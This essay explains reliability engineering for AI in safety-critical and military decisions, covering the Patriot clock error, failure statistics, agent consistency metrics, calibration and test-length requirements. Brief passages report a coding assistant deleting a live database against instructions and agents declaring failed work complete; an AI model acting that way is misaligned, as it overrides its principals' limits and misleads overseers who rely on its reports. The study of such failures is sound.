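# Reliability and feedback requirements for AI in safety-critical decisions

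## Learned systems, rare tasks and high stakes

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. To build one that finds tumours in scans, engineers gather thousands of scans that doctors have labelled. They then run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the software, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the doctors' labels. Nobody writes down what a tumour looks like. Hospitals, carmakers and armed forces use learned systems, and in some of those uses a wrong output can kill people.

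In engineering, reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under stated conditions. Engineers have long experience establishing it for valves, relays and ordinary programs. It is harder to establish for learned systems, especially on rare tasks.

### Terms, with civil examples

A safety-critical decision is one in which an error can kill or badly injure someone. Examples include a hospital monitor sounding an alarm for a failing heart, software moving an airliner's control surfaces, and a system shutting down a nuclear reactor when it overheats. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* explains that this international standard defines safety through risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, so an error rate that would be trivial in a film recommender may be intolerable in a reactor.

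A demand is an occasion on which a system must act correctly. For a heart monitor, each cardiac arrest is a demand, and so is each period when it should stay silent. A reactor's shutdown system may go years without a demand. An airliner's software faces demands continuously, so engineers measure its failure rate per hour.

A failure is a demand on which the system does not do what is required, whether or not anyone notices. For safety equipment that mostly sits idle, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, use the probability that the item cannot perform its specified function if a demand occurs, averaged over the interval between regular tests. The interval matters because a fault such as a stuck relay can go unnoticed until the next test, or until the reactor overheats and the relay does not respond.

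Counting failures requires knowing the ground truth, meaning what was actually true. On the ward, a nurse reaches the bed within seconds and finds out whether the heart has stopped.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what is needed in its real setting. Suppose the reactor's specification requires the control rods to drop whenever a sensor reads above a set limit. Engineers verify the system by feeding it high readings and confirming that the rods drop. The system can pass this test and still fail validation, for instance because the limit is too high or the sensor isn't where trouble would start.

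Operating conditions are the situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. For the airliner, they include weather, loads, altitudes and occasional broken sensors. A thousand test flights in calm air provide very little evidence about how the airliner flies with ice on its wings.

### What changes when software learns

A deadly fault in programmed software can be easy to describe once someone finds it. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery on duty there did not engage the missile. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to one calculation.

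The Patriot's computer used a missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where the missile would appear next. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. When the program converted that count, its 24-bit registers lost some precision, and the loss grew with the count. After one hour, the time was off by 0.0034 seconds and the search area by about 7 metres. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so the time was off by about a third of a second and the search area by 687 metres, and the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

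Army officials could have used simple arithmetic to predict when the system would stop tracking Scuds. Israeli data, which they had two weeks before the attack, showed the search area shifting by 20 percent after 8 hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, and the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, so tracking would fail after about 20 hours. The officials did not make this calculation, but they did have the program corrected. GAO's staff later checked the correction by performing the key calculations themselves.

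The Patriot's history also shows why verification is not enough. It was designed for use in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and its designers expected crews to move it after a few hours. In the Gulf, crews used it against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound and kept it in one place for days. The software could have passed a test run under the original conditions.

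A learned system has no equivalent of that one calculation. It contains ordinary code, but the behaviour that matters depends on numbers set by training, which a person cannot read as rules. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) contrasts today's generative models with older expert systems, which reasoned from explicit rules that a person could inspect. A modern model may print its reasoning, but the paper warns that the printed steps can differ from the process that produced the answer.

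The trouble starts earlier, with the specification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that most verification, whatever the technique, needs a specification that reflects the requirements. An engineer can write the correct formula for the Patriot's search area, but nobody can write one for "this shadow is a tumour", which is why developers train systems on examples. Requirements for machines with learned parts do exist, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as scattered through regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and people's unstated expectations.

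The field is partly responsible for this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that developers came to see machine learning as an entirely new kind of software and widely abandoned the usual practice of writing down requirements. That seems right but incomplete. Engineers can specify and verify many requirements for a tumour finder, such as how fast it must respond and what it must do with a blurred scan. But they can only test the central requirement, that it identify tumours correctly, on a sample of cases.

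A system can be unsafe even when each component meets its specification, because components interact. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, though no single part appears to have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that operating systems and databases have a long record of similar surprises, so the problem did not begin with learned systems.

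Learned systems add a dependence on data. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025) observes that any pattern or anomaly in the training set can influence the trained system's behaviour. This includes patterns that nobody intended to teach. Suppose most of the tumour scans in a training set came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner. The system may learn to associate the mark with the diagnosis, and it will then score well on further scans from that hospital and badly on scans from elsewhere.

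Retraining a model to correct one kind of error can also disturb answers that were right before, because the same internal numbers contribute to many different outputs. Engineers call this entanglement and summarize it as "changing anything changes everything". *Fixes That Fail* (2021) studies cases where improving one model makes a larger system worse, often because a second model has learned to work with the first one's old outputs. It also cites earlier work in which certain training techniques raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but made the same networks worse when engineers reused them for other recognition tasks.

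GAO could check the Patriot repair by checking one calculation. Pan and colleagues recommend that after retraining a model, engineers document the change and retest the parts it affects, since evidence about the old version may no longer hold. In an entangled model, it is hard to know in advance which parts those are, so the cautious approach is to retest all of it.

### Why war is an extreme case

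How much this matters depends on the task. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) sort military work by whether relevant data are plentiful and whether people can define in advance what they want done. They expect automation to succeed in logistics and administration, which meet both conditions. When the goal is clear but data are sparse, a machine has a poor basis for carrying out its instructions. Their example is targeting errors, in which a machine may fire on civilians or friendly forces.

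The data are sparse partly because armies train for war but seldom fight. In *The use and abuse of history by the military*, Speller explains that past wars have a strong influence on officer education because, for soldiers, "learning on the job tends to get people killed". Speller also warns that history does not repeat itself. This is also a problem for a model trained on the last war, because the next one will differ. Exercises help, but they are based on someone's guess about what the next war will be like. In its summary of a 2021 report by Arthur Holland Michel on autonomous weapons, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research similarly cautions that such systems may not perform in real use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

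Models have improved greatly since Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020. Newer ones may need far fewer examples of a particular task to do it well, which eases the shortage of training data. This helps much less with the shortage of test data, because measuring how well a model performs in war still requires cases from war with known answers.

In war, an opponent may deliberately try to defeat an AI system, a problem that cardiac arrest alarms don't face. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem" or poison the data on which the system learns. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, lists spoofing by hostile AI systems among the reasons why data good enough to prevent surprise are often missing. An opponent can therefore make a good test result a poor guide to later performance,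 and will tend to target the tasks the system does best.

Outcomes are also hard to observe. After the Gulf War, the Patriot's project manager assessed that it had succeeded against 70 percent of the Iraqi Scuds. GAO's April 1992 testimony to Congress, *Operation Desert Storm*, found that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it. GAO's second *Operation Desert Storm* report, published that September, found that only about 9 percent of engagements had strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud containing Patriot fragments. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the interceptor had come close. The 9 percent includes only demonstrable successes, and the actual success rate is unknown because the Army had not collected the data needed to determine it.

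The gap arose because US commanders did not use the portable recorders available to them, fearing that the recorders would shut the Patriot down without warning. Israeli commanders used theirs, and the data exposed the clock error. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) also found that many of the postwar claims for the F-117 aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

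Finally, errors in war are irreversible, whereas a nurse can silence a false alarm. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the Scud struck.

Each of these difficulties occurs somewhere in civilian life. Reactors rarely need their shutdown systems, banks face fraudsters who adapt, and an airliner crash can't be undone. Decisions in war tend to involve all of them at once.

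### A running example

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows how learned systems, rare tasks and high stakes combine. An air force develops a model to identify military targets in overhead images. The model labels each building military or civilian and gives a confidence score. Engineers train it in peacetime on 50,000 labelled images from exercises, the air force's own bases and archive pictures of a likely opponent's territory. They test it on another 1,000 images held back from training, and it labels 980 correctly. The air force accepts it. Analysts first use it operationally on the opening day of a war, running it on several thousand buildings in a few hours.

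Each building is a demand on the system, and a wrong label is a failure, whether it puts a clinic on a target list or leaves a missile store off it. Ground truth is what the building was being used for that day. The test measured agreement with what analysts believed when they labelled the picture, perhaps years earlier. This is slightly different because buildings change use, and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows the harm that can result.

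The operating conditions have also changed. By the opening day the opponent has scattered its units, set out decoys and moved a headquarters into an office block, and there is smoke over the city. Little of this was in the test images. The day's results will not quickly correct the model's errors either, because a bombed building may leave little to examine, and if the model has labelled a real missile store as civilian, probably nobody will check it.

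The 98 percent score therefore measures the model's performance only on 1,000 peacetime pictures. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and comes with documented evidence, and that the evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. An officer deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how reliable it is at the task it will actually face, how anyone could establish that before the war with so few real cases to test it on, and how that assessment can stay accurate once the war has begun and the opponent has started to adapt.

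## What reliability means and how it differs from accuracy

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, adopted the engineers' definition of reliability almost word for word. It defines robustness separately, as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action.

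A system can have one of these properties without the others. A model that labels buildings correctly on clear days and badly through smoke is reliable for clear days but not robust. It is controllable only if somebody finds out which labels were wrong. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure the AI they adopt is designed to have all three properties, but it sets no numerical standard for any of them.

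### Reliability as a number

If a system fails on each demand with probability p, and failures are independent, the probability of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a system that runs continuously, let λ (lambda) be the failure rate per hour. To get from the rate to a probability, divide the running time t into many short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without failure is about 1 minus λ times the length of the slice. Multiplying these chances together, and letting the slices shrink, gives

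R(t) = exp(−λt)

where R(t) is the probability that the system runs for t hours without failing. Take an invented rate of one failure per 10,000 hours. The chance of 1,000 hours without failure is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. The chance of 10,000 hours without failure is exp(−1), or only about 0.37, even though 10,000 hours is the average time between failures.

The formula assumes that λ is constant, meaning that a system that has run for 100 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started. This was not true of the Patriot battery at Dhahran, whose clock error grew with every hour. A learned system's failure rate can also change with its operating conditions.

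### Errors over many steps

The same multiplication applies within a single task. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools, often over many steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 0.999 per step, the probability rises to about 0.90. To complete 99 in 100 such tasks, the agent needs about 0.9999 per step.

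This calculation assumes that any error ruins the task and that errors are independent. The first assumption is often too pessimistic, since agents fix some of their own mistakes. The second can make a system look either less or more reliable than it is. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave the wrong answer. When errors cluster, more runs of a long chain of steps finish without any error, but one model becomes less useful for checking another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mislabels 1 building in 100 and a second copy checks its labels. About 1 building in 10,000 would end up with a wrong label if the two erred independently, but 1 in 100 would if they erred on the same buildings.

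### Two agents with the same accuracy

Two agents that attempt the same set of tasks many times can both be 80 percent accurate in different ways. Agent A always solves the same 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B has an 80 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five tries | 80% | 99.97% |
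| Tasks solved in all five tries | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Researchers call the second row pass@k and the third pass^k, where k is the number of tries. For B, pass@k is 1 − 0.2ᵏ and pass^k is 0.8ᵏ, so as k grows, pass@k approaches 1 and pass^k approaches 0.

The last row comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026). When an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of this quantity over all tasks. A's p is 1 or 0 on every task, so it scores 1. B's p is 0.8 on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. No agent with 80 percent accuracy can score lower than B, because any difference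 in p between tasks raises the average of the squares.

Engineers can list the tasks that A fails and avoid using it for them. If B fails a task today, it will probably succeed when they rerun the task tomorrow to find out what went wrong. A is therefore usually the better choice for safety-critical work, provided that people can recognize in advance which tasks it will fail and can manage without it on those tasks.

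Real models differ in this way too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran leading models five times on each of a set of software engineering tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better on average than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earning full marks on 26.6 percent of its runs against 23.4 percent. Opus also solved more tasks at least once, 47 against 36, but Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs and Opus only 9. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right would prefer Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most variable results on individual tasks, but the variations cancelled out in the average, so its overall score was the steadiest from run to run.

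Picking the best of several attempts requires a way to tell which one is right. A programmer can often check by running the code, but an officer with five different labels for the same building has no such test.

### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed safety practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power, cars and railways. They found four concerns that recurred under different names, and devised measures of each for AI agents.

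Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. It can be assessed by comparing an agent's repeated runs by outcome, the mix and order of actions, and resource use. An agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request is hard to plan around, even if it succeeds both times.

Robustness is how well an agent maintains its accuracy when conditions change. The measure is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.75, while one with 40 percent accuracy in both conditions scores 1.

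Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeds. For each task, let c be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average of (c − y)² over all tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues use safety in a narrow sense, to mean that failures do limited harm. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent therefore scores 0.99. For this reason, they leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, and recommend treating it as a separate hard limit.

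None of these scores is a probability of failure. The classical definition of reliability needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions, and an appendix to the paper explains that general-purpose agents have none of these. An agent may reach the right result by a forbidden route, or encounter a web page unlike any in its tests. Rabanser and colleagues therefore call their scores a working measure, not a new definition of reliability. The scores also fall short of Pan and colleagues' standard for a reliability claim. The classical definition is easier to apply to a system with one narrow job. A building label is right or wrong, so the main thing missing is knowledge of the mix of buildings the model will encounter.

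### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used its airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

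Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero for models that allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as numerical rounding and server load. The researchers also reworded each instruction five times, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They changed date formats and the names of data fields, and introduced faults such as timeouts into a fifth of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used another language model to judge violations.

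Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke rules less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Rewording the instructions still hurt several models' performance on GAIA.

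Five runs is a small sample for measuring consistency, and it makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B would score about 0.49 on average in a five-run test, well above its true 0.36, because five tries often come out alike by luck. The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 of the airline set's original 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues put the faulty tasks back in, the agents looked less predictable. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence appears overconfident if an error in the ground truth causes it to be marked wrong.

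Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with faults, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because, in the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times. The chance of recovery is 30 percent on the first retry, 50 percent on the second and 70 percent on the third, so only about a tenth of the faults persist, or about 2 percent of all calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents meet in use.

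*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a later study with newer models, found much larger losses. It compared ordinary versions of tasks with versions that added hazards in the agent's surroundings, over 202,290 runs of 16 models. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9 percent to 46.3 percent, while the five weakest lost about half as many percentage points. Trying again rarely helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 percent of the ordinary tasks on a single attempt, but with hazards it solved only 44 percent even when the researchers counted the best of four attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the ordinary tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so rankings on ordinary tasks were a poor predictor of rankings on hazardous ones.

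*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that models' reliability was also uneven on elementary prompts. An error in an elementary step can spoil a longer task that depends on it.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making models more capable does not remove the need for separate tests of reliability, because accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can state full confidence every time and be correct. Current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks, they argue, and researchers keep writing harder tasks.

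The second half of that answer has held up better in some areas than in others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best models solved under 2 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, when it appeared in November 2024. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on a later, different set from the same series. The way consistency is calculated also supports the objection. An agent with accuracy p must have an outcome consistency of at least (2p − 1)², which is already 0.96 at 99 percent accuracy. At that level, the gap between an agent like A and an agent like B nearly disappears.

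In safety-critical work, a system's few remaining failures matter most. A system that meets a million demands a year and handles 99.9 percent of them correctly still fails 1,000 times. People can take over the cases it gets wrong if they are all of one recognizable kind, but if any case could fail, nobody knows which ones to check. The 99.9 percent also holds only for the mix of cases in the test. A more capable system fails less often, which is valuable, but people still need to know which cases it will get wrong.

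Another objection is that some of these qualities are not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users weight the measures to suit the job. For safety-critical decisions, people will nearly always want consistent outcomes, but they may not want the agent to follow the same steps every time, since an agent that can change its steps may cope better when a tool breaks.

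Two limits of the study matter more for military use. It leaves out deliberate attacks, which are a normal part of war. Rabanser and colleagues also claim that such tests could have caught several well-known failures in advance, including one in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. But they matched each failure to a suitable measure afterwards and did not test the systems involved.

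### Confidence and abstention

A failure does less damage if it comes with a warning. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty and could not refer the question to a better source.

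Agents can fail silently in the same way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study of ten models in Claude Code, a program for running coding agents. Three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. The models were older than today's leading ones.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

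An agent's confidence reports need discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that the agent should give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use those reports to decide which answers to check. Both calibration and discrimination raise an agent's score on the Brier measure. The agent above scores 0.84, while one that reports 100 percent on every success and 0 on every failure scores 1.

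Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These models had become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at picking out the tasks they would fail.

Discrimination makes abstention useful. A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes the case to a person, usually because its confidence is below some threshold. The invented model that labelled 980 of 1,000 buildings correctly could pass its 100 least confident labels to an analyst. If its confidence discriminates well, those 100 might include 18 of the 20 errors, leaving 2 among the other 900. If its confidence is uninformative, the analyst will do the same amount of work, but the 100 labels will include only about 2 of the errors, leaving about 18 among the rest.

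Pan and colleagues count abstention as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. That seems right only if someone can take over in time. A heart monitor that abstains during a cardiac arrest has failed, even if it correctly detected that its reasoning was incomplete. The definition of failure therefore has to state when the system may abstain and who acts if it does.

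### Task length at 50 and 80 percent success

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes widely cited estimates of how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80 percent.

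A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape at higher success rates, its 99 percent horizon would be about half a minute. This extrapolation goes well beyond the data, and a few faulty test tasks could change it greatly.

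Horizons have since grown much longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 50 percent estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

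A time horizon is still a measure of accuracy. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours might always solve the same half of the 12-hour tasks, like agent A, or solve each 12-hour task half the time, like agent B.

Figures from real work show that the length of task agents can handle falls even more steeply as the required success rate rises. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80 percent horizons, and its published ratios work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. An extrapolation from METR's benchmark gave 26.7 hours for the leading models at the same success rate. The size of this gap is uncertain, because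 Naam is comparing an extrapolation with messier work and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The two sets of OpenAI figures are compatible, since an agent can complete nearly half of the tasks that take a person a few hours and still reach 80 percent success only on those that take minutes.

Safety-critical systems must be far more than 80 percent reliable. The target in aviation certification is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate so low that testing alone can hardly demonstrate it.

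### Reliable systems that are unsafe, and safe ones that are unreliable

A reliable system can still be dangerous if its requirements are wrong, a fault that validation is meant to catch. If a hospital also uses its adult drug-dose software in the children's ward, the software can calculate every dose exactly as specified and still harm children. Consistency can also mislead, because an agent that fails the same task on every run has an outcome consistency of 1.

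A system can also be safe or consistent without doing its job well. If a reactor protection system shuts the plant down whenever a sensor flickers, it will probably never cause a meltdown, but the plant will not supply dependable electricity. Similarly, an agent that declined every task would do very well on several of Rabanser and colleagues' measures. Its outcomes would never vary, it would break no rules, and if it reported zero confidence each time, its predictability score would be perfect. These measures are meaningful only alongside how often the agent completes its tasks.

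Declining to act is safe only when there is a safe state to fall back on. Operators can shut down a reactor and keep it cool, but an airliner in flight and a missile defence battery under attack have no such state.

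## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose a hospital will buy a heart monitor only if it misses at most 1 in 1,000 cardiac arrests. The maker tests it on recordings of past arrests, and it catches every one. Even a perfect score is weak evidence that the monitor meets the requirement if the test is short, because a monitor that misses 1 arrest in 100 still has an 82 percent chance of catching 20 in a row.

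### The zero-failure rule

Engineers commonly want a system that is not good enough to have at most a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. With n independent demands and a failure probability of p on each, this means

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the test needs about 3/p demands, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

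If the system fails once, the test has to be longer. The chance of at most one failure in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals 0.05 when n is about 4.7/p.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

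Allowing one failure lengthens the test by almost 60 percent, and allowing two raises the total to about 6.3/p. Engineers must decide before the test how many failures they will allow. If they extend the test each time the monitor fails, a poor monitor gets several chances to pass. If they repair the monitor instead, they are no longer testing the same system.

Confidence of 95 percent means that a monitor worse than the stated limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean a 95 percent chance that the monitor is good enough. Good monitors can also fail the test. One that misses exactly 1 arrest in 1,000 will catch all 2,995 only 5 percent of the time, and one that is ten times better will do so only 74 percent of the time. The maker therefore needs a monitor much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing.

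The hypothetical building model from earlier made 20 errors on 1,000 pictures. This supports a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that its error rate on pictures of the same kind is at most about 2.9 percent. To claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the air force would need to test the model on 2,995 pictures with known answers and find no errors.

For a system that runs continuously with failure rate λ per hour, the condition becomes exp(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so the test must run for about 3/λ hours without a failure. Showing that a system meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would therefore take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Testing a thousand machines at once would still take about 340 years.

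The target is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If one system on each aircraft just meets the target, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that the system will fail catastrophically on at least one aircraft, and an airliner has many such systems.

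### The case against relying on tests

In the early 1990s, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered whether there was an easier way to get the evidence. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts from the premise that life-critical systems need failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Engineers who treat the software as a black box, feeding it inputs and checking its outputs, have to wait for failures to occur. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, the first failure takes an average of about 1.14 million years to appear on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

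Engineers can measure how much a program improves as they repair it and extrapolate to estimate how many repairs it needs, but the remaining bugs can take too long to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to published data for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and predicted that it would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each bug takes longer to appear than the one before, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

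Another approach is to calculate the reliability of the whole system from that of its parts, usually several versions of a program that vote on each output. The calculation is easy if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that proving independence takes as much testing as proving the whole system reliable. They conclude that engineers must either accept a reliability target low enough to test or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and they like neither option.

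They found one exception, for systems that rarely face a demand in use and take a fraction of a second to test. Engineers can compress many years of such a system's use into a short test. With one demand a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years shrink to 1.3. Many learned systems run this fast. But the testers must also find out whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program and, for a tumour finder, may require a biopsy.

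Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by working out how much confidence each kind of evidence can justify. They agree that repairs bring diminishing returns, because testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. In one study of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Their best-known result concerns a system that has never failed in testing. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which a person states a prior belief as a set of probabilities and updates it on the evidence. They derive it for hours of running, but the version for separate demands is just as short. Suppose the tester starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the updated density for p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting through m more demands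 is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over that density, which is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If a system has handled n demands without failure, the probability that it will handle the next n without failure is just over one half. After 10,000 demands without failure, for example, it has only about an even chance of handling another 10,000 without failure. Similarly, a tester who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure.

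A uniform prior is far too pessimistic for a carefully engineered product, since it gives even odds that the product fails more than half the time. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their prior is unrealistic, so they also worked out what a tester would have to believe beforehand to reach a given conclusion. Suppose a tester wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In their examples, the tester must already have put that chance at 46 to 50 percent before the test, so the test barely raised it.

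The confidence then has to come from somewhere else, such as the developer's track record. Setting m to 1 in the formula gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successful products in a row, a person who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at 11/12. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the product misses its target. Mathematical proof can help with ordinary programs, though proofs can contain mistakes, and they rely on a description of the system and its surroundings that may be wrong. A tumour finder can't be proved correct because it has no complete specification.

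Engineers may still be able to build extremely reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue, however, that nobody can know a system is this reliable until it has been in use for a very long time. Their paper is over 30 years old, but the same arithmetic applies to learned systems.

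### What every test assumes

All these calculations assume that the test demands are independent and representative of real ones, that the system does not change, and that someone notices every failure. Leaving out hard cases or overlooking failures makes a system look more reliable than it is.

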